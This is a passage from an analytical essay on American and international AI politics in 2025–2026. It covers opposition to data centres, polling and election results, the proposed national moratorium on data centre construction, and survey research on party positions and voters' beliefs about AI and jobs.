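Andreessen has emphasised the second change. In a January 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he described an old bargain in which founders built companies, grew rich, gave their money away and received public admiration, and he said that Democrats had broken it. This is close to a textbook account of lost status, though Andreessen has a reason to prefer a story about broken promises to one about taxes. Leading the Future's allies sometimes use similar language about their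 opponents. Hunt has warned of policymakers falling for "fringe ideology", and Lonsdale has complained about "crazy populists", but insulting an opponent is weak evidence that someone feels they have lost status.

The network's choices fit a policy motive better than a grievance about lack of respect. It supported Democrats who seemed likely to accept a national framework, including some who criticised the industry. It singled out Bores for a law that went further than it wanted, but ignored Lasher, who supported a moratorium on building data centres. If respect had been the main concern, there were many ruder Democrats to attack. The donors' personal giving is harder to interpret, because in 2024 and 2026 the Republican Party offered them both lighter regulation and public praise. It would be easier to tell which motive mattered more if a Democratic leader offered light rules while still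 denouncing billionaires, or if a Republican praised founders but regulated them strictly.

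## Opposition to data centres

Most advertisements from the AI industry's super PACs avoided the subject of AI, but other campaigns attacked the industry's data centres, which voters could see. These buildings house the computers that train and run AI models. According to MPR News (2026), the number of political advertisements that mentioned data centres rose from a handful in January 2026 to 62 in June and about 164 in August. Of the advertisements MPR News counted, Democrats ran 127 and Republicans ran 67.

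A compute threshold is a hard issue, but most people can form a view of a noisy building that uses a lot of electricity. *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Disputes over electricity rates and land use are also much older than AI, so data centres met all three of Carmines and Stimson's requirements for an easy issue almost at once.

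### Water, tax revenue and power bills

People who live near a site bear most of the nuisance. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that a Meta data centre uses roughly 10% of the daily water in Newton County, Georgia, and that car crashes rose by 600% in a small town near a Meta site in Louisiana after construction began. In return, a county can gain construction work and property tax. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says that American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. "Supported" usually includes jobs at suppliers and in the shops where workers spend their wages, so the total is a poor guide to how many permanent jobs one county will get. Tax breaks for developers can also cancel much of the local gain.

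The effect on household bills is harder to judge, because a large new customer can raise or lower other people's bills. In a hypothetical example, a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year for power plants and wires, and its customers buy a million megawatt-hours. A new data centre then buys another 250,000.

| | Fixed costs | Electricity sold (MWh) | Fixed cost per MWh | Share paid by a household using 10 MWh |
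|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 million | 1,000,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Data centre uses spare capacity | $100 million | 1,250,000 | $80 | $800 |
| Utility spends $50 million more and everyone shares the cost | $150 million | 1,250,000 | $120 | $1,200 |

If the data centre paid all of the extra $50 million but none of the older costs, the household would still pay $1,000. The effect on households therefore depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and how regulators divide the cost of expanding it.

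Independent evidence from 2025 fits both possibilities. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, as in the second row. But the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that covers Ohio, New Jersey and all or part of 11 other states, attributed about $9.3 billion of one year's $14.7 billion capacity bill to data centres. Capacity payments go to power plants for promising to be available when needed, and utilities pass much of the cost on to households.

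Neither finding measures how a particular data centre affected its neighbours' bills. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) mentions an increase of 267% over five years, but that figure does not measure this either. It comes from a Bloomberg News analysis of wholesale prices in the worst-affected places, and the wholesale price is only part of a household bill. Fear of higher bills was reasonable in Ohio, where supply was tight, but data centres do not raise bills everywhere.

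### Both parties turned against them

Local opposition grew early in conservative states. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) describes Georgia and Indiana as leaders of bipartisan opposition. It cites Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, which found that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by the end of June. Construction was also booming, so some of the increase may only reflect the larger number of projects to oppose.

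*Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 36% of registered voters would support a data centre in their community, 32% would oppose one and 32% were unsure. The authors' firm, Navigator, does research for progressive groups. They give the party results only as net support, which was +15 among Republicans and −5 among Democrats. If about a third of each party was unsure, roughly 27% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats were opposed. The first row below uses those estimates.

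| Poll | Question | Democrats opposed (%) | Republicans opposed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | One in your community | about 37 | about 27 | about 10 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in MPR News, June 2026 | One in your community | about 67 | about 50 | about 17 |
| Academic survey, August 2026 | One in your community | 76 | 52 | 24 |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia, October 2026 | More construction for AI | 79 | 47 | 32 |

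The August figures come from *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by survey researchers. The differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance or to the pollsters' methods. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll is the least comparable because it covered only Georgia and its question was about additional construction in general. A Republican who wants the country to build more data centres may still not want one next door, which would make the partisan gap larger on the Georgia question. Only repeating that question in Georgia would show whether the parties there are moving apart.

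The national polls still suggest some partisan sorting, but a much larger rise in opposition across both parties. If the December estimate is right, Republican opposition roughly doubled in eight months, while Trump was urging communities to accept data centres. Politico asked the same question in January and August 2026 and found that support for a data centre within three miles of home fell from 37% to 24%, while opposition rose from 28% to 41%.

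Trump supported data centres, but Republican voters' opposition to them still rose, which suggests that these voters did not simply take their position from him. His support may have slowed the rise, which would explain why opposition grew more among Democrats, but Republicans' greater trust in AI companies could have had the same effect.

### A building ban with AI safety conditions

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a nationwide halt to data centre construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes the halt as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The Senate text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), begins with warnings from AI executives and scientists.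 It includes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and quotes the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

The bill would stop construction and upgrades at any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover other sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that did all of the following and expressly lifted it:

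- The federal government would review AI products before release and approve those that were safe, including for "the future of humanity".
- Workers would share in the gains from AI, and policies would prevent job losses.
- New data centres would not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
- Affected communities could reject a project, and the jobs would be unionised.

A data centre developer could resolve every local objection and still be unable to build, because Congress had not set up a system for approving AI models. That system would be stricter than the California bill vetoed in 2024, which left AI developers to test their own models. The sponsors were using a popular local complaint to gain leverage for a much less familiar policy.

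Blocking new data centres has a weakness as a safety measure, because existing ones could keep running. Companies that already had enough computers could go on training models, while competitors without them could not catch up. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) predicts that local limits will raise the value of data centres that already have power and approvals.

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium in March. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed with Trump's interior secretary that it would wave a "surrender flag" to China. The bill partly addresses this objection by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, but it could not stop China from using chips made in China.

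Support for a national moratorium on data centre construction grew after the election. Josh Hawley urged his fellow Senate Republicans to pass one before they lost their majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium*, 2026). On 17 November, a group of leading and incoming House Democrats also called for one (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Supporting a pause in construction does not commit any of them to the AI approval system in the Sanders bill.

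### Local votes, Texas and Ohio

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to The National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra public hearings for large industrial projects. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, reported that 43 cities voted to restrict development. The totals differ because trackers include different measures, and some of the votes were only advisory.

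Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres. The cap is close to a ban for AI purposes, since 100,000 American households use about 120 megawatts on average. A milder measure in Maine imposed a 180-day pause, and state law may protect projects that already had permits.

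Candidates from both parties responded to the opposition. Texas Governor Greg Abbott promised in 2025 to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced a halt to new data centre permits in 2026. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state was still issuing some. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", promised a real moratorium and won. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Texas advertisement that opened with someone asking a chatbot, "Why is my electric bill going up?"

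In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Husted had voted for tax breaks for developers but had also sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centres need. Opponents blocked the bill in the Senate, and Trump said he would have signed it. Abbott and Husted both moved towards the voters' position, rather than voters taking a cue from their leaders.

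Democratic leaders also acted against data centres. Although New York governor Kathy Hochul had insisted on a weaker AI safety law, she signed the country's first statewide moratorium on AI data centres, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor, a total of 56%. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the issue as data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as AI and data centres. If the question named both, voters worried about jobs or extinction could have given the same answer as voters worried about a substation.

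The question also let voters call any number of subjects important. About nine in ten told CBS News (2026) that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue as most important, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. The answers also don't show whether voters who called data centres a major factor supported or opposed them, but opposition is likely, since 76% in NBC's poll opposed having one in their own community.

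The national swing to the Democrats is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI, because Trump's approval stood at 38%, prices were high and most voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake. An investment analyst told Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but CBS drew the opposite conclusion from its exit polls.

The August survey offers somewhat better evidence that opposition to data centres affects voting. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with Democratic voting after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But people who had already decided to vote against Republicans may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but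 still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### An experiment with environmental messages

Arguments about electricity could change what people think of AI more generally. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels. Others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read neither.

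All the answers below are on scales from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Control group | Change after positive message | Change after negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

The negative message changed beliefs roughly five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Its effect on support was statistically significant (p = 0.027) in a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. The fall in support after the positive message was not significant (p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract reports it as a finding. The positive message concentrated on energy efficiency in buildings, while the negative one covered AI in general, so the two were not exact opposites.

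People who read the negative message also became about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the message didn't discuss it. Complaints about power use may therefore make people distrust AI in general, which would give them another reason to oppose data centres. The experiment can't show whether such messages divide the parties, because Brodeur and colleagues attributed none of them to politicians. They attributed them to scientists and journalists, whose identity made little difference.

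### Neighbours, offers and outsiders

If material interests drive opposition, people near a proposed site should oppose it more than others in their own party do. District figures are too coarse to test this, but they make it unlikely that Democrats are more opposed because more data centres are being built near them. *What Most Battleground House Districts Have In Common*, a Politico analysis (Allen and Baustin, 2026), found about 1,500 data centres planned or under construction in 232 congressional districts, split almost evenly between the parties.

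The local votes are a rough test of Republican opposition. In Urbana, Ohio, in a county that Trump has won easily, 76% voted for an outright ban, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. If 60% of those voters were Republicans, at least 36 of the 76 points came from them, even if everyone else supported the ban. At least 60% of Republican voters there would then have backed it, compared with the 52% of Republicans who opposed a local data centre in the national survey. But such measures reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half began as citizens' initiatives.

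Compensation has been tested less, because politicians have mostly offered protection from costs rather than a share of the gains. In March, Trump asked technology companies to commit to generating their own power, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed to require. In the December poll, an argument for building data centres while making companies pay their fair share had net support of +44, compared with +4 for an argument for slowing or stopping construction. Many voters were open to a bargain then, but they were responding to arguments rather than an actual offer, and opinion hardened afterwards.

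People mostly give practical reasons. When the August survey asked respondents to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Only 10% raised utility costs unprompted, yet 77% told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned about data centres raising electricity costs. Campaign advertisements about bills may have worked by reminding people of a cost that was not their first objection.

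Complaints about outsiders are more common among politicians and organisers. Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wants a statewide moratorium with exceptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on secrecy agreements and "sweetheart deals". He said developers were not working "in partnership with communities". Mother Jones describes the dispute as part of a longer struggle against environmental racism, in which Black residents of Memphis and other cities have demanded a say over what companies build near them. Trump said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre, which gave opponents a different reason to feel insulted.

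The demand for a say fits the status account, but it also serves material interests, because a town that can refuse a project can bargain for a better deal. Some of the November measures require public approval before construction begins. Voters' responses in those towns to credible offers of lower bills or more tax revenue will help show which motive matters more.

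## Jobs, regulation and party lines in other democracies

Left-wing and right-wing politicians disagree about AI in many democracies, but multi-country surveys find much less division among voters. These studies focus on jobs and regulation and barely cover catastrophic risk, so they can show whether the American pattern holds elsewhere only on the first two subjects. They are more useful for judging the role of material interests, because several of the researchers recorded respondents' occupations.

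### Party families in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (*Meeting the Coming Wave*, 2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, and to record whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and which remedies the speaker proposed. They gave the model the text of each speech but not the speaker's party. Its decisions about which speeches concerned AI and work matched a human coder's in 97.8% of a test set of 538.

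The researchers then sorted parties into seven families. A speech could mention both a threat and an opportunity, so the shares below can add up to more than 100%.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and investment |
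| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment and support for adoption |
| Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Investment and support for adoption |
| Radical right | Much the same, with threat slightly more common | Investment and support for adoption |

A left-right division over AI therefore exists well beyond the United States, but the main centre-left parties mostly agree with the right on remedies. The radical left is the exception, and Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data centre construction most resembles its positions.

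Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the remedies that speakers mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Income support, shorter working hours and similar measures made up only 2.3%, although political scientists who study automation had expected parties to argue about compensating people who lose out from it. Training was about equally popular in every party family, probably because it suits both politicians who want faster adoption and those who want to protect workers from it.

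The radical right's position on AI is hard to explain by its voters' material interests. Earlier studies linked workers' exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties, so a party that followed those interests would have reason to warn its voters about AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties instead discuss AI in terms they already use, such as national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. On this evidence, Steve Bannon's hostility to AI companies looks unusual for the nationalist right, although his campaigns were mostly about subjects other than work.

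Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after controlling for party family, country and year. In the United States, the partisan gap in trust in the government to regulate AI similarly reversed when the presidency changed parties. Some differences that look ideological may therefore reverse at the next election, though the study of parties did not follow individual parties into and out of office closely enough to show this.

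These parliaments still rarely discuss AI and work. The subject rose from about 0.2% of speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026, and the collection contains only about 160 relevant speeches per parliament, so comparisons between individual countries are rough. The categories of remedy are also broad. Over a third of the discussion of regulation concerned copyright, creative work and the media, and only 13% concerned human oversight, platform work and the use of algorithms to manage staff, so a party that "favours restriction" may be more concerned with protecting musicians from AI companies than office workers from their employers.

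### Voters in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which ideology did not predict support for regulation, also included an experiment. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

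Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the aim had made no difference, each would have won half the time. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found gaps only about a quarter as large for the proposals' other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, so American voters are not unusual in this. It was weaker in India and not statistically significant in China, the only non-democracy in the sample.

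The researchers had predicted that left-leaning people would favour government-written rules more than right-leaning people would. They found no such difference, and ideology made no clear difference to the other two choices either. People's views of AI mattered more, with a stronger preference for safety among those who considered it risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally.

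This is good evidence that old arguments about the economy do not determine opinion on AI, but it is weaker evidence that parties do not. The researchers measured ideology with three questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. A German Green and a German Social Democrat could answer all three identically and still follow their parties to different positions on AI.

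American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, while German and British respondents preferred international ones. The American result may hide a partisan split, because Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides when Fox News asked a similar question.

### Demand that parties were not meeting

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why parties had mostly not campaigned on regulating AI, though they would seem to have a reason to if voters want it. Their preregistered experiment, which has not been peer reviewed, covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

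Among the 3,304 people in the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Party leaders rarely mentioned the subject on Facebook, and the main parties' election programmes gave it little space. The Italian programmes were written for the 2022 election, before the release of ChatGPT, so the omission is unsurprising. Public demand for intervention may also have been shallow. Only 24% knew that language models work by predicting patterns. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the petition website.

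The other participants read a short speech by a fictional politician. The politician promised that AI would bring growth and new jobs in one version, warned of job losses and lower wages in another, and balanced the two in a third. Participants could then sign a petition that took one of the same three positions, or refuse to sign any.

| Speech | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene (points) | Change in share willing to sign a petition (points) |
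|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act, which would explain the parties' silence. Their result is better evidence that optimistic and balanced messages mobilise voters poorly, because the pessimistic speech, the kind a party campaigning against AI would use, did not make people less willing to sign.

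The researchers also report that the speeches reduced polarisation, in the sense of how widely opinions were spread rather than whether they divided along party lines, because participants who signed a petition became more likely to choose the balanced one. The politician had no party, so the experiment included no party cue. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. For a lasting effect, a party would have to repeat its message for years, and its opponents would respond.

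Earlier research that Battiston and colleagues cite gives politicians another reason for caution. Promises to protect workers helped candidates less when the threat came from automation or AI than when it came from immigration or companies moving jobs abroad. Voters can more easily blame a foreign competitor than software that many of them use themselves.

### Four beliefs about winners and losers

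Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues used a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians to examine what people think AI will do to the economy. Their paper was first circulated as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* and later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They applied latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people who give similar patterns of answers to several questions. Researchers do not have to define the groups in advance, and the method estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group.

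The researchers found four groups, which Magistro (2026) describes in *Mapping the Mindsets*: Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, Substituters think it will replace them, Skeptics doubt that it will have the promised effects, and Uncertains do not know. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, a summary of Magistro's next project, instead describes Skeptics as people without decisive views. If that description is more accurate, two of the four groups are undecided.

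Substituters tend to favour restrictions such as taxes on automation, strict AI regulation and limits on immigration. Complementers prefer measures that help workers adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The groups also vote differently, and the paper concludes that beliefs about AI already divide voters "along existing partisan lines".

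That conclusion is narrow, because beliefs can predict votes even if each party contains many people from every group. The Substituters' preferences also cut across the American parties, since Republicans are keener on limiting immigration and Democrats on regulating AI. A politician from either party could appeal to these voters, which fits the paper's warning that the divisions could easily be used politically.

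Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, goes further and writes that voters are "already sorting themselves into opposing camps". A single survey from November 2023 cannot show that voters' views are changing. It also cannot show whether people vote for a party because of their beliefs about AI or hold those beliefs because of their party. Magistro's new project will survey 2,000 Americans four times over 18 months to see how beliefs change and whether the changes differ by party.

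Politicians may not share their voters' beliefs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. If national politicians differ from voters in the same way, cues from party leaders could change public opinion considerably once people notice them.

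### Do people in exposed jobs think differently?

If the interest account is right, people whose work AI can do will be more in favour of restricting it than people of the same party and education whose work it cannot do. No published estimate makes exactly this comparison, but two come close.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between occupation and support for regulation after controlling for education, income and ideology, among other things. This counts against a simple version of the interest account. However, the study compared types of occupation and did not measure how many of a person's tasks AI could perform. It also controlled for how risky people considered AI, which could hide an effect of occupation. For example, a translator might want regulation because AI threatens her livelihood. If the analysis compares her only with plumbers who are equally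 worried about AI, her occupation will seem irrelevant, even though it is why she is worried.

Battiston and colleagues did measure exposure, by matching each participant's job description to one of 513 occupations and using an existing index of how much of each occupation's work language models could affect. Among the 5,703 people in the more exposed group, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.9 points, compared with an insignificant 0.9 points in the whole sample. Exposed workers may therefore be easier to mobilise, even if they don't start with very different opinions. But the researchers examined about a dozen subgroups, so one or two such results could be due to chance. They also controlled for education but not for party.

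In that experiment, the pessimistic speech made participants much more likely to mention job losses as a reason for politicians to act, but it did not make them think their own jobs were at greater risk. They seem to have been worried about other people or the country as a whole, which is still a concern about material harm but not self-interest.

A more personal demonstration had a different effect in an experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues cite. Workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video changed their support for restrictive measures such as automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Many people may not yet connect AI with their own work. If so, occupation could become a better predictor of opinion as they see what the systems can do.

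For now, perceived risk predicts attitudes better than occupation does. This does not show that self-interest shapes those attitudes, because perceived risk is itself an attitude. Someone who dislikes AI companies, or distrusts the government that promotes them, may call the technology risky even if it doesn't threaten them personally.

### Pay and professional standing

The workers in Anelli's experiment could have objected to a machine that can do their main task because it threatens their pay, because it makes their skill less special, or both. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) used a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India to try to separate pay from the other things people get from work. Jacobs is affiliated with Google DeepMind, which supported the research.

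A third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, for instance because it gave them a sense of purpose. Another 26% valued it mainly for the pay and benefits, 23% for the company of other people and 17% for recognition and prestige. The proportions were similar at all income levels and in white-collar and blue-collar jobs. One in five would have stayed even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary to leave.

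Workers who cared mainly about pay were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most in favour of redistribution, as the interest account predicts. But the expectation that AI would damage jobs in their industry was more strongly linked to political pessimism, and to the belief that the political system is "rigged", among workers with non-monetary motives. Jacobs concludes that AI could provoke a political reaction through both material and non-material losses, although a survey at one point in time cannot establish cause and effect.

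Some non-material losses are not losses of status. A nurse who loves caring for patients would mind losing that work even if nobody admired her for it. The workers who cared most about prestige would have left for the least money. Half of them would have accepted about 60% of their salary, compared with 70% for workers who cared mainly about pay. Over half of the prestige group said they would then start a business or look for another job, so many may have expected to win recognition elsewhere. Status politics in Gusfield's sense concerns the rank of a whole group, and an individual cannot restore a profession's authority by changing jobs.

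*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people, but a stronger preference for government rules over self-regulation by companies. Generative AI affects skilled office work that earlier automation mostly spared, so if these people were defending the value of their expertise, they would probably be especially keen to put safety first. Their answers look more like the attitude of people who expect to gain from AI. But the group includes managers who might use AI to replace staff as well as lawyers and writers whose skills it might devalue, so the result is a poor test of how those lawyers and writers feel.

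Evidence on compensation gives the status account more support. Jacobs cites research showing that welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by earlier technology from moving towards right-wing populist parties. The workers Anelli studied changed their views on restricting AI but not on redistributing income. If money were all that mattered, more generous benefits should have appealed to both groups. However, restrictions also protect wages, and a worker may reasonably trust a law that preserves a job more than a promise of future benefits.

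### Two parties or many

The argument that voters divide along party lines over AI faster in a two-party system is an inference from how party cues work, and no study has tested it. With only two major parties, a leader who takes a position also shows the other party's supporters what to oppose. In a multiparty system, a left-wing voter may hear the social democrats welcome AI, the radical left condemn it and the Greens do some of each. Parties that expect to govern in coalition also have reason to avoid positions they might soon have to bargain away.

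This advantage depends on each party's leaders agreeing, which is harder in a large party. American Republicans fought among themselves over preemption, and California Democrats over the state's 2024 bill. A small party does not need to please a majority, so it can take a clear position early, as the radical left has done in many parliaments. Parties may therefore take distinct positions sooner in multiparty systems, although the public divides sooner in a two-party system once party leaders have settled on a line.

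Gaps between parties also mean different things in the two systems. In the invented example below, each country has 1,000 voters, half of whom want AI restricted.

| | Voters | Want AI restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: left party | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Country A: right party | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Country B: small radical party | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Country B: all other parties | 900 | 420 | 47% |

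The gap is 20 points in country A and 33 points in country B. But the phi coefficient, which measures how closely opinion lines up with party, is 0.20 in both, because so few people in country B vote for the party that stands out. Party families can therefore differ widely in parliament even when the public is hardly divided along party lines. This may partly explain why Chueri and Törnberg found such a distinctive radical left while ideology predicted so little among voters.

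Canada would be a better comparison with the United States than Germany or Italy, because it elects its lower house under similar winner-takes-all rules but has several national parties. Researchers would need to ask Canadians and Americans the same questions about AI before and after party leaders took opposing positions, and compare how much each party's supporters changed their answers.
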